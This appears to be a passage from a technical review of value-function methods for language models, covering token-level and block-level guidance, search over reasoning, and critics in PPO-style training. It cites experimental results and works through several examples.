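Always taking the highest-valued of eight candidate tokens gives the most correct answers but very few distinct ones. VGB keeps the variety of ordinary guidance and removes most of its errors, but takes 23 times as many steps. A version with momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, avoids most of the extra steps but does not keep VGB's closer match to the target distribution.

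A developer who can check answers can use less computation than VGB by repeating token-level guidance until an answer is correct. At 58% accuracy, this takes fewer than two attempts on average, or about 29 steps. VGB is more useful when no checker is available or when the mix of responses matters.

To test the mix, the authors gave both methods the true reward at the last token and measured where the opening brackets fell. Over 12 difficult openings, VGB's average error was 0.25, against 0.39 for token-level guidance, and VGB had the lower error on all 12. Sampling from the unguided model until a completion is correct gives the exact distribution, but it took an average of 604 steps. VGB took 416, so it saved only modestly at this length.

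In another experiment, the delay in the value function arose naturally. The model wrote bits in groups of four or five. The last bit of each group depended on whether the sum of some earlier bits was odd or even, and a response earned the reward only if every group ended in 0. Neural networks learn odd-or-even rules slowly, so for much of training the scorer detected a mistake only after the last bit appeared. During this period, VGB found correct responses in less wall-clock time than token-level guidance, and its advantage grew with length.

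The evidence on ordinary language is more limited. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB matched the target distribution of test-case lengths better, with an error of 70 against 92, but was no better at matching the distribution of object types in them. The advantage in accuracy disappeared when the scorer used the language model's internal state for only the latest token instead of an average over the response so far.

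The same model was also tested on writing a sentence without the letter e, which it did unaided in 6 of 10,000 attempts. Blocking every token that contains an e does not look ahead, and one sentence produced this way contained the word "hamburgars". GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those produced by blocking. The value was based on a constant chance of failure per token, so no scorer was trained.

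The guarantees apply only to scorers for which the ratio between estimated and true weights is close to 1, at least on average over text from the optimal model. Regression usually controls the squared error instead. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which the squared error of the soft value is small on text from both the reference model and the optimal model, but no algorithm that relies on the scores can recover a large share of the best responses.

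### Value functions that do not amplify errors

Some value functions avoid the repeated bonus without backtracking. Call the estimated weight W. It is consistent if

W(s) = Σ π_ref(a | s) · W(sa)

at every prefix. This means that W is the exact weight function for some target, though perhaps not the intended one. The three-letter estimate fails this test. After a prefix that ends in b, its exact weight is 1, in suitable units, but the average over the next letter is 1.05 because of the bonus for a.

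With a consistent W, token-level guidance samples exactly from the target that W defines, so the only error is the distance between that target and the intended one. Rohatgi and colleagues measure this with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two models give to the same set of responses. If all weights are within a factor κ of the truth, the distance is at most √(2 ln κ), regardless of response length. Without consistency, their bound for responses of H tokens is H times as large. For κ = 1.1, the consistent bound is 0.44, while the other exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, at three tokens.

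Implicit value functions are consistent by construction, because the ratio π_tuned/π_ref always averages 1 over next tokens sampled from the reference model. This is a proposed explanation for why implicit functions worked better than explicit ones at the token level in integrated value guidance.

The explanation is incomplete in two ways. First, consistency makes it harder to achieve a small κ. Suppose DPO produced a tuned model that writes the letter "a" 52.4% of the time. Its ratio is perfectly consistent, and guidance with it generates the same skewed text as the faulty explicit scorer did. The proposition still holds because the weights of long responses are now badly wrong. A typical 1,000-letter response from this model has about three times its proper weight. For every complete response to stay within 10% of its proper weight, errors in the same direction could average no more than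 about 0.01% per token. Training has to avoid the accumulated error, since guidance no longer adds any. The authors acknowledge that implicit functions may be harder to learn.

Second, the proof covers only guidance with the original reference model at α = 1, where guidance is unnecessary. A larger base model breaks the consistency condition. In the earlier example with the 1% chance of the good token, the ratios after B average 0.06 under the large model instead of 1. Changing α generally breaks the condition too. Some protection probably remains when the base model resembles the reference, but this is an inference from the mathematics, and no theorem or experiment here supports it.

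Another possible explanation, also an inference, is that a language model learns to compare all possible next tokens with one another, whereas an explicit scorer rarely sees two alternatives to the same token in training. If so, implicit functions would make fewer errors between neighbouring candidates, rather than amplifying them less. Guidance can also be useful without consistency. The explicit scorers that Hu and colleagues trained improved responses substantially when applied to every token, even though nothing forces these scorers to be consistent.

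### Steering only some tokens

If errors enter at each steered token, then steering fewer tokens should let in fewer errors as well as saving computation. Hu and colleagues add a gate that decides at each step whether to apply the value function or to sample from the base model unchanged. They compare gates based on four kinds of information:

- chance, with each token steered at a fixed probability;
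- position, with only the first tokens of the response steered;
- entropy, a measure of how evenly the base model spreads its next-token probabilities;
- attention, based on how far back in the text the model is looking.

They also tried the change in entropy or attention from one token to the next. A threshold on entropy itself gave the best results at nearly all steering rates. Random gating did poorly, so steering less often is not enough by itself. Steering the early tokens worked well for safety at low rates, but soon stopped helping and made responses to general instructions worse.

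Entropy might work because gating on it limits guidance to places where it can change the text without overriding the base model's near-certain choices. When the base model gives its first choice 99%, a token with the remaining 1% needs a score 4.6 higher to draw level at λ = 1. Smaller differences barely matter, and a difference that large overrides a near-certain choice. When two tokens are equally likely, even a small difference in score changes the outcome.

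The best threshold was close to 1.0 for most models and tasks, roughly the entropy of a choice between two or three equally likely tokens. Harmful prompts led to more steering at the same threshold because the base models' next-token predictions were less certain, especially near the beginning of the response. This also explains why the position gate did well on safety.

Most models performed best with 20% to 80% of tokens steered. The table compares gated steering with steering at every token, both using scorers trained with the aggregate loss. The reward model's scores have no fixed range, while GPT-4o's run from 1 to 10.

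| Base model and test | Reward: none | Reward: every token | Reward: gated | GPT-4o: every token | GPT-4o: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful prompts | −10.27 | 12.86 | 12.66 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful prompts | 3.67 | 15.95 | 15.45 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful prompts | −23.34 | 1.34 | 0.95 | 5.49 | 5.33 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, general instructions | 2.55 | 4.16 | 6.20 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
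| Qwen3-4B, general instructions | 2.39 | 9.70 | 11.07 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general instructions | −12.50 | 1.54 | 1.37 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

On harmful prompts, gating keeps nearly all the benefit of steering every token but rarely adds to it. Gating clearly improves only the two Qwen models' scores on general instructions. On those instructions, steering every token more strongly could lower the reward, while gated steering still worked at a higher λ. The 20–80% range comes from trying many thresholds on the evaluation prompts, so a developer who has to fix the threshold in advance should expect slightly worse results.

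The reduction in compute is easier to establish. Steering a fifth of the tokens with ten candidates each adds about two scorer runs per generated token. This roughly matched best-of-8 with complete responses, which takes eight base-model runs per token. Hu and colleagues call this a fourfold reduction, but it is closer to 2.7-fold when the base model's own run is counted. Combining gated steering with best-of-K cut sampling time at equal quality from 59 to 11 seconds for Qwen3-1.7B and from 51 to 3 seconds for Llama-3.2-3B, but about doubled memory use.

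The authors caution that some tokens with low entropy still have large consequences. For example, a model that confidently begins a harmful answer would not be steered. Even so, entropy has become a common trigger for intervention. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* also intervenes only where entropy is high, but it uses the gradient of a reward model to choose a token to insert, then generates several versions of the following segment and keeps the best.

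### When guidance makes responses worse

Uncertainty shows where the base model might need help, but the guidance may be no more reliable there. Gan and colleagues studied this with Nudging, a method that replaces the base model's token with one from a small aligned model whenever the base model's top probability falls below 0.4. Nudging uses no value function, so the results apply only indirectly to value guidance, but both approaches rely on a second model at tokens where the base model is uncertain.

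Across nine pairs of models and six benchmarks, the effects of guidance ranged from large gains to scores below the unguided base model's. Qwen3-1.7B guiding the larger Qwen3-8B did badly on all six benchmarks, so a shared family and vocabulary did not guarantee success. Overlap between the paired models' likely tokens also did not predict which pairs would work, although with nine pairs the study could have detected only a strong relationship.

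Pairs with more frequent intervention tended to do worse, significantly so on three of the benchmarks. Gan and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which a bad token leads the base model into unfamiliar text, where it becomes uncertain again and triggers more bad tokens. The correlation could also arise because some combinations of model and task are harder. It does not mean that each pair would benefit from less guidance, since Qwen3-1.7B intervened often when guiding Llama-3.1-8B yet raised the number of correct answers on 100 school maths problems from 11 to 27.

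Cutting off guidance once interventions exceeded 15% of tokens lowered the results on the affected problems for every pair tested.

| Guiding model and base model | Nudging | Nudging capped at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B | 27 | 25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 46 |
| Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B | 59 | 55 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-9B | 67 | 58 |

Unlike an entropy gate, the cap removes help based on how much the response has already received, not on whether the next token needs it. The last pair intervened on only about 10% of tokens overall but still lost nine correct answers, presumably because individual responses went over the cap.

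Gan and colleagues propose averaging the two models' probabilities at uncertain tokens instead, with more weight on whichever model is more confident. In tests with 100 prompts, the largest improvement over Nudging was 50%, from 10 correct responses to 15. On the full test sets, the three pairs they tried gained between 0 and 2 percentage points, all within the margin of error.

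## Choosing among blocks of text

Block-level selection chooses among continuations that the base model generates, without changing the model's probabilities. It runs the scorer much less often than token-level guidance does and needs only samples from the base model.

### Two algorithms

Mudgal and colleagues introduced blockwise best-of-K, which works as follows:

1. The base model samples K continuations of M tokens each from the current prefix.
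2. The value function scores the prefix with each continuation attached.
3. The program keeps the highest-scoring continuation and discards the rest.
4. The process repeats until the kept block contains the end-of-sequence token.

An early mistake in a kept block is permanent. Block-level beam search reduces this risk by keeping several prefixes at once. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, describe a version with these steps:

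1. The search starts with W copies of the prompt.
2. The base model samples K blocks for each of the W prefixes, which gives WK longer prefixes.
3. The program keeps the W best of these, whichever prefixes they came from.
4. When all W are finished, it returns the one with the highest score.

With W = 1, this is blockwise best-of-K. If the block is also as long as the whole response, there is only one choice to make, and the method becomes ordinary best-of-K. If each block is a single token and K covers the entire vocabulary, the method is token-by-token beam search.

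For the same K, blockwise best-of-K and best-of-K generate about the same number of tokens, but with the blockwise method, a user can start reading after M tokens instead of waiting for K complete responses. Beam search with several prefixes loses this advantage because a later round may drop the prefix the user has already read.

### How far selection moves the model

Best-of-K has a simple bound on its KL divergence from the base model. Rank all the blocks the base model could write by their scores, and let u be the probability that a random block scores lower than a given one. For a single sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of K samples, its density is K · u^(K−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the chosen blocks:

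ln K + (K − 1) · E[ln u] = ln K − (K − 1)/K,

because E[ln u] is −1/K for the best of K. The divergence of a whole response is the sum over its blocks, so for blockwise best-of-K

KL ≤ (ln K − (K − 1)/K) × number of blocks.

With K = 4, each block adds at most 0.64 to the KL divergence from the base model, so four blocks add at most 2.55. The bound for best-of-50 on complete responses is 2.93. The two methods may therefore move about equally far from the base model, although best-of-50 generates fifty responses' worth of tokens and blockwise selection generates only four.

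The formula is exact when the candidates never tie, and otherwise it is too high, most of all for short blocks. For example, if there are two possible next tokens and the more likely one has probability 0.99, four sampled tokens will usually be identical, and the true divergence is at most 0.03 instead of 0.64. The graphs in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* use this upper bound for block-level selection, so they overstate its divergence, especially for shorter blocks.

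### Why the highest score is not the optimal choice

The optimal model for the KL-penalised objective generates each block with probability proportional to π_ref · exp(V_soft/η). A program could approximate this by sampling K blocks from π_ref and choosing one with probability proportional to exp(V_soft/η). If it instead always chooses the block with the highest V_soft, regardless of how much better that block is than the others, the strength of the selection depends on K rather than η.

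The earlier example with tokens A and B shows the drawback of this. A always leads to a reward of 0.6, B leads to a reward of either 1 or 0, and η is 0.25.

| Method | A | B, then 1 | B, then 0 | Expected reward | KL | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal model | 28% | 70% | 1% | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Best of 4 complete responses | 31% | 68% | 0.4% | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
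| Best of 4 at each token, soft value | 6% | 88% | 6% | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Best of 4 at each token, average value | 94% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Choosing among four complete responses (K = 4) comes very close to the optimum. This depends on a suitable K, since K = 2 achieves 0.70 and K = 8 achieves 0.71. The result still agrees with theoretical findings, cited by Mudgal and colleagues, that best-of-K is almost optimal for this objective.

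Single-token blocks do worse with either value. With the soft value, the program picks B unless all four samples are A, a stronger preference than the penalty justifies. With the average value, it picks A unless all four are B, and the result is below the base model's 0.55. A wrong ranking does more harm under a hard maximum. Token-level guidance with the same average values reached 0.69 because it still picked B 40% of the time.

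### Controlled decoding's experiments

The experiments by Mudgal and colleagues date from 2023 and 2024, and most concern human preferences. They used PaLM 2-XXS, the smallest of Google's PaLM 2 models, both to generate responses and as the starting point for the scorer.

Block-level selection looked best on the simplest task, writing longer replies in Reddit conversations. With the CD-Q scorer and K = 6, it gave about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. The KL formula implies that responses were about three blocks long if the divergences were equal. Both methods produced longer replies for a given divergence than PPO, DPO or token-level guidance.

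The results were weaker when the reward came from preference data. A larger PaLM 2 model judged whether responses were more helpful and harmless than the base model's. Token-level guidance offered little improvement over the methods that train the model. Block-level selection helped substantially with either the CD-Q or the FUDGE scorer, but it did not match best-of-K. On summaries, block-level selection beat IPO, a variant of DPO, but again fell short of best-of-K. Best-of-K has an advantage because it ranks complete responses with the reward model itself, which was more accurate than either scorer at predicting preferences.

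Larger blocks gave a better trade-off between win rate and divergence on the helpfulness task. Some of this advantage may be an artefact, since the KL bound penalises short blocks too heavily. Blocks of more than 32 tokens were not tested because the savings over best-of-K would disappear.

They also tested whether a scorer could be reused:

- With a different base model from the PaLM 2 family, the same scorer performed about as well as best-of-K on both length and helpfulness.
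- Selecting by helpfulness alone made responses longer. Adding a negative score for length removed this effect but lowered the win rate, and neither scorer needed retraining.
- Applied to a model already tuned with DPO, selection with K = 8 matched what K = 32 achieved on the untuned model, at a divergence of about 5 in both cases.

The last figure adds the DPO model's divergence of 2.5 to the bound for selection. This sum is approximate, and the true total could be higher, because selection favours high-reward responses, which tend to be those DPO had already made more probable.

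At equal K, block-level selection produced longer replies than best-of-K applied to a DPO model, and the difference in length grew with K. When both methods were applied to the same DPO model with K = 4, their replies were equally helpful.

### Scoring blocks with two small models

Zhou and colleagues score blocks with an implicit value function computed from a small tuned model and its untuned version. The program converts each finished block to plain text and then to the small models' tokens, so these models can have a different vocabulary from the base model, unlike in token-level guidance. The method also works with a commercial model that returns only text.

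The first tests used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 tuned with DPO on artificial preferences. A separate reward model generated these preferences and also scored the final outputs. The search kept four prefixes, extended each four ways and used blocks of five tokens. It was compared with best-of-16 and with emulated fine-tuning, which uses the same pair of models at the token level. On summaries, block search did much better than both and nearly matched direct tuning of the large models. On positive film reviews, emulated fine-tuning did better where the vocabularies allowed its use, though only at the best of five strengths. The quality of a summary depends on longer passages than the tone of a review, which a single word such as "love" or "hate" can decide.

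With the total fixed at 16 candidates, keeping one prefix and extending it 16 ways worked best for reviews. Keeping eight prefixes and extending each two ways worked better for summaries, probably because a promising opening can still lead to a poor summary.

The harder test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo judges each response against one of its own, and the win rate is corrected for length. The guides were two existing 7-billion-parameter chat models, Zephyr and Tulu, each paired with its version from before DPO. On their own, Zephyr and Tulu had win rates of only 13.2% and 9.5%.

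| Base model | Unguided | Best-of-K, Zephyr | Blocks, Zephyr | Best-of-K, Tulu | Blocks, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 11.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 16.7% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% | 22.4% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 36.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 19.8% |

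Block search beat best-of-K in all ten comparisons, though many of the differences are small enough that each alone could be due to chance. Choosing among complete responses accounts for about two-thirds of the average gain with Zephyr and about a third with Tulu. Emulated fine-tuning was possible only for the two Llama-2 models, and it changed their win rates by at most about one point.

Beam search cannot return to a prefix it has dropped. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, remove this limit with Monte Carlo tree search, the family of algorithms behind the Go program AlphaGo. The program keeps every prefix it has explored in a tree and repeats four steps:

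1. It walks from the prompt to an unexplored prefix, at each fork taking the branch with the highest sum of score and exploration bonus.
2. The strong model extends that prefix with several blocks.
3. The weak pair scores each new prefix.
4. Each earlier prefix on the path takes the highest score found below it.

The exploration bonus increases with the probability the strong model assigns to a branch and with the model's uncertainty about what comes next, and it decreases as the search visits the branch more often. At the end, the program ranks the complete responses from the most promising branches by their full implicit scores.

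Passing the maximum up the tree matters more than the uncertainty term. For summaries by Llama-3-8B, replacing the maximum with the average lowered the final reward from 2.18 to 1.46, while removing the uncertainty term lowered it only to 2.12. A maximum suits a search for one good response, although it also favours branches that the weak pair scores too highly.

Ding and colleagues report that their method raised the reward for Llama-3-8B's summaries from 1.89 to 2.19, or 15.9%. The percentage means little because rewards have no natural zero.

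The comparison on instruction-following is more informative. The guides were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and its untuned version, and two reward models scored the outputs of eight base models. Under both reward models, tree search scored highest for six of the eight, and block-level beam search for the other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But beam search left several models worse than no guidance, including Tulu-2-7B, which fell from −0.13 to −0.73 on one reward model and from −6.48 to −8.04 on the other. One possible reason is that the two guides differ by a whole course of instruction training, so their ratio reflects format and style as well as preference.

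All of these results with implicit value functions concern preferences or tone. Zhou and colleagues left open whether a pair of weak models can also help a strong model on tasks with verifiable answers.

### Searching through long reasoning

Models that reason at length before answering produce text with no clear division into steps, so process reward models are hard to apply. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training an explicit scorer on every token, with correctness as the reward, and using it to score blocks of fixed length.

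They built the training data from about 45,000 maths problems:

1. Four reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, wrote 14 solutions to each problem.
2. The program cut each solution at four random points.
3. The 1.5B model completed the solution from each cut.
4. A checker labelled each completed solution correct, incorrect or unfinished at the length limit.

This gave 56 completions per problem. After the researchers removed problems on which all 56 had failed, 2.5 million completions remained. The scorer is another copy of the 1.5B model with a new output layer, trained by cross-entropy to predict the label from every token of the completion. Its probability for "correct" estimates an average value, the chance that the 1.5B model will finish correctly within the limit. Larger models contribute varied openings, but a single model writes every ending, as in Q♯. Training took a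 day on 128 GPUs.

The search samples two blocks of 4,096 tokens from each kept prefix and keeps the best half of all the candidates. (The paper calls sampling two blocks per prefix a beam width of 2, but W in the algorithm above is half the total budget.) Larger budgets work better when divided among several independent searches. The final answer comes from a majority vote over the finished responses, weighted by their scores.

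The table gives average accuracy on four high-school competitions from 2024 and 2025, with 30 problems each.

| Base model | Budget | One response | Majority vote | Value-Guided Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 256 | 19.4% | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 128 | 38.2% | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 64 | 49.8% | 59.6% | 61.0% |

The abstract gives a budget of 64 for the 45.7% result, but the results table gives 256. Most of the improvement for the 1.5B model comes from voting. Weighting the votes by the scorer raises accuracy from 39.7% to 43.2%, and choosing between blocks adds the last 2.5 points, or three problems out of 120. The researchers used one of the four competitions, AIME 2024, to choose the scorer's checkpoint and the search settings. The average gain from block selection was about the same on the other three, so it does not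 depend on including the competition used for tuning.

Two further tests clarify where the gain comes from. When the program picked blocks at random but still weighted the final vote, accuracy was lower, so the intermediate scores help. When the program returned the single highest-scoring response instead of taking a vote, search was no better than ordinary best-of-K. Search improves the pool of responses, but the scorer is not reliable enough to pick the best response without a vote.

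Selection also shortened the average response from 12,793 tokens to 11,219. Up to half of the base model's responses reached the 16,384-token limit, often without an answer. The scorer counts an unfinished response as a failure, so part of the benefit may come from avoiding reasoning that reaches the limit before finishing.

Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring adds well under 1% to the computation, or 0.024% for the 1.5B base model. They assume that each score takes as much computation as processing one token, but the scorer has to process all 4,096 tokens of a block. By the paper's own formula, this takes as much computation as generating the block with a model of the scorer's size. Scoring therefore adds about 100% for the 1.5B base model and about 11% for the 14B one. The added delay is far smaller than these percentages because the scorer can process a whole block in parallel, which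 is much faster than generating it.

The advantage over majority voting shrinks from about 6 points to 1.4 for the 14B model. Wang and colleagues suspect the 14B model's reasoning is too unlike the scorer's training data. The scorer may also undervalue approaches that only the larger model can complete, as a pair of small models does in token-level guidance. The smaller budget could also have reduced the advantage.

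*KARL*, a March 2026 report from Databricks AI Research, applies the same method to agents that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. A block is one step of the agent: a search query, a summary of its history or a final answer. The agent writes two candidates for each step, and a 4-billion-parameter scorer picks one. The program runs only the chosen query, so the scorer has to rate each query without its results. The scorer learns from the agent's own past attempts, with a loss that skips the text returned by the search tool.

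The researchers repeated this search 17 times per question and combined the results. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the answer is usually the name of one person or thing that fits several clues, the score rose from 59.6 to 70.4. This gain combines the effects of better steps and 17 attempts. A closely related agent with no value function went from 58.5 to 69.5 by writing 20 answers and merging them, so repeated attempts could explain much of the gain.

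### What sets the best block size

| Method | Task | Reward | Best block size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled decoding | Helpful dialogue | Preferences | 32 tokens, the longest tested |
| Weak-to-strong search | Positive film reviews | Tone | Short |
| Weak-to-strong search | Summaries | Preferences | Intermediate |
| W2S-AlignTree | Positive film reviews | Tone | Usually 1 token |
| W2S-AlignTree | Summaries | Preferences | Slightly longer |
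| Value-Guided Search | Competition maths | Correctness | 4,096 tokens, from a range of 16 to 16,384 |

Shorter blocks allow more choices for the same number of generated tokens. Suppose the reward is the sum of independent, normally distributed contributions from each part of a response. The best of four complete responses is then 1.03 standard deviations above average. Dividing the response into four equal blocks and choosing the best of four each time gives 2.06, because each block's reward has half the standard deviation of the whole response's and the four gains add up. This equals best-of-32 with an eighth of the generated tokens and nearly the same KL bound. Similarly, choosing the best of six for each of three blocks gives 2.19 and best-of-50 gives 2.25, close to the match that Mudgal and colleagues found on response length.

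That calculation assumes exact scores. If each score has an independent error as large as the standard deviation of the whole reward, most of the advantage disappears.

| Selection | Responses' worth of tokens | KL bound | Gain, exact scores | Gain, noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 complete responses | 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| K = 4 over 4 blocks | 4 | 2.55 | 2.06 | 0.92 |
| K = 4 over 16 blocks | 4 | 10.2 | 4.12 | 1.00 |
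| Best of 32 complete responses | 32 | 2.50 | 2.07 | 1.46 |

With noisy scores, going from four blocks to sixteen adds little reward but quadruples the KL bound. The candidates for a short block differ only slightly in value, so scoring errors determine most choices. This could explain why block-level selection matched best-of-K on length, where the CD-Q scorer was accurate, but not on helpfulness. It could also explain the preference for long blocks in mathematics, where it is seldom clear after a few dozen tokens whether an approach will work. Short blocks still work well when the score is reliable early, as it is for the tone of a review.

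Blocks can also be too long. Selection cannot fix an error in the middle of a block without discarding the good text around it, and with K = 2 both candidates may contain errors. In competition maths, a block of 16,384 tokens covers the whole response, so there are no later blocks to choose among.

Long blocks delay the output. A chat user may not want to wait for several hundred tokens before seeing any text, but delay matters less for a maths problem, where the user needs only the final answer. Very short blocks require frequent calls to the scorer and, with a commercial model, to its API. Zhou and colleagues used blocks of 100 tokens instead of 30 for GPT-3.5 because the API did not cache computation between calls, so every block required processing the whole prefix again.

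## Using value functions to train the model itself

Guidance requires running the value function every time the model writes a response. Training uses the same kind of score to change the model's weights, so the developer can discard the value function afterwards.

### PPO's critic

The critic in PPO is an explicit token-level value function, usually a copy of a language model with a new output layer. For each prefix, it predicts the reward that the model in training will earn if it finishes the response. Training repeats four steps:

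1. The current model writes a batch of responses, and a reward model or a checker scores them.
2. The critic scores every prefix, and the program computes an advantage for every token.
3. The language model's weights change to make tokens with positive advantages more probable and the others less so. PPO stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by a set ratio, often 20%.
4. The critic's weights change to bring its predictions closer to the observed rewards.

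The standard formula for step 2 is generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

Â_t = δ_t + λ_GAE · δ_{t+1} + λ_GAE² · δ_{t+2} + …

Here s_t is the prefix before token t, r_t is zero until the last token, and V is zero after the end. λ_GAE usually appears in papers as plain λ.

Suppose a three-token response ends correctly and earns a reward of 1. The critic estimates the value at 0.5 before the first token, 0.2 after it and 0.9 after the second. The three δ's are therefore −0.3, +0.7 and +0.1, so the first token looks like a mistake and the second like its correction.

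| Method | Token 1 (mistake) | Token 2 (correction) | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAE, λ_GAE = 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| GAE, λ_GAE = 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| GAE, λ_GAE = 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Reward minus a group average of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At λ_GAE = 1, the mistake gets a positive advantage because this response happened to succeed. If the critic's estimate of 0.2 is right, four in five responses with the same mistake fail, and the mistake gets −0.5 in each of those, so its average advantage is still −0.3. At λ_GAE = 0, the mistake gets −0.3 every time, but this value depends entirely on the critic. If the critic wrongly predicted 0.6 after the mistake, the mistake would get +0.1 in every such response. Raising λ_GAE therefore makes the advantage noisier but less sensitive to the critic's errors.

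The critic's target also changes during training, because each PPO update changes the model that finishes the text. A scorer for guidance usually predicts the reward that a fixed reference model will get. In the earlier example with tokens A and B, B has a value of 0.5 at the start of training. At the optimum for η = 0.25, the model follows B with the good token 98% of the time, so B's value is 0.98, or 0.83 after the KL penalty. If the token rewards include that penalty, the critic's target starts at the average value and ends at the soft value. *VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, sets the critic's learning rate to twice the language model's so that the critic can track these changes.

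### Replacing the critic

PPO became standard on preference tasks, but most of the dispute over critics is about maths problems with checkable answers. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested how well PPO's critic estimates values on such problems. To get reliable values for comparison, they sampled 256 continuations from each intermediate prefix and counted the correct ones. When used to pick the best of five possible next steps, the critic did little better than chance for most of training. Its errors were also larger at later steps in a solution.

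The critic's explained variance, a common diagnostic that measures the share of the variation in rewards the critic predicts, did not reveal this problem. It was between 0.7 and 0.9, but a critic can score well by recognising easy problems, even if it cannot tell a good next step from a bad one.

VinePPO replaces PPO's critic with the average reward of nine fresh continuations sampled from the start of each reasoning step. The change in this value estimate from one step to the next becomes the advantage of every token in the step. With VinePPO, RhoMath 1.1B matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the updates and a third of the time, although each update took up to five times as long. For DeepSeekMath 7B, PPO needed 2.8 times as many updates and 1.5 times as much time to reach the same accuracy. Because the two methods differ only in how they estimate values, this is good evidence that the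 critic was limiting PPO's performance.

Longer solutions require more computation. A solution with ten equal steps needs 81 continuations from its nine internal boundaries, which together use about as many tokens as 40 extra solutions. This is practical for solutions of a few hundred tokens but much less so for those of 30,000. Zhang adds that the estimates are unbiased only for the way the continuations were sampled, since feeding text back into a model may not exactly reproduce its original state.

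GRPO is cheaper because it gives up on values within the response. If response i earns r_i, all its tokens receive

Â_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each token in a correct response gets +1.73 and each token in an incorrect one gets −0.58. If all 16 earn the same reward, the group contributes nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to groups whose rewards vary little, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits this step. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO.

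### Repairing the critic

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) traced PPO's failure on long reasoning to two practices from preference training. One was that developers often started the critic from a reward model, which tends to give lower scores to less complete text. The critic's predictions therefore rose along the response regardless of content, and the errors accumulated in the advantages of the early tokens. The language model came to favour those tokens, and its responses became too short for proper reasoning.

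The other habit was to use λ_GAE = 0.95 for the critic's training targets. The final reward then reaches a token 100 positions earlier with a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so the critic learns almost entirely from its own predictions. Value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) trains the critic on a frozen model's responses before PPO begins. It then uses λ_GAE = 1 for the critic's targets and keeps 0.95 for the language model's advantages.

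| Accuracy on AIME problems, Qwen2.5-32B | 8,000-token context | 16,000-token context |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% | – |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% | 48.8% |

The paper's introduction reports a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, but this compares PPO at the shorter length with VC-PPO at the longer one.

*VAPO* adds a rule that adjusts λ_GAE to the response length L:

λ_GAE = 1 − 1/(αL).

With its setting of α = 0.05, λ_GAE is 0.98 for a 1,000-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token response. The final reward then strongly affects roughly the last 5% of the response, whatever its length. The reward's weight for the first token is only about e⁻²⁰, so credit for early tokens comes almost entirely from the critic.

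VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 50 for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, and 5 for ordinary PPO. Removing critic pretraining lowered VAPO's score to 11, removing the separate λ_GAE settings lowered it to 33, and removing the length rule lowered it to 45. But four of VAPO's seven changes do not concern the critic. One of these, an extra loss that imitates correct responses, adds about six points and is not used in DAPO, so the critic may account for closer to four points of VAPO's ten-point lead.

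In the *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) experiments, VC-PPO's early advantage shrank until the trained model was only marginally better than those trained without critics. As a remedy, the paper proposes a generative critic, which had a much lower estimation error than the usual critic at every model size.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found a more specific weakness. They sampled at least 128 continuations from each of 19 points in 64 responses. The chance of success often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. Hu and colleagues had seen the same flatness in scorers for guidance. If a response earns R and the critic's predictions v_t have mean v̄, then

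average of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of v_t.

Li and colleagues interpret the variance term as a penalty on any change in value within the response. The identity is correct, but the true values still minimise the loss on average, as they do in regression on every prefix. The penalty is a plausible cause of flat values only because real critics have limited data and capacity.

Hu and colleagues' aggregate loss keeps only the first term. Li and colleagues keep the whole loss but apply it only 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, and once more near the end if the response is long. Unlike the aggregate loss, their loss still has the true values as its target.

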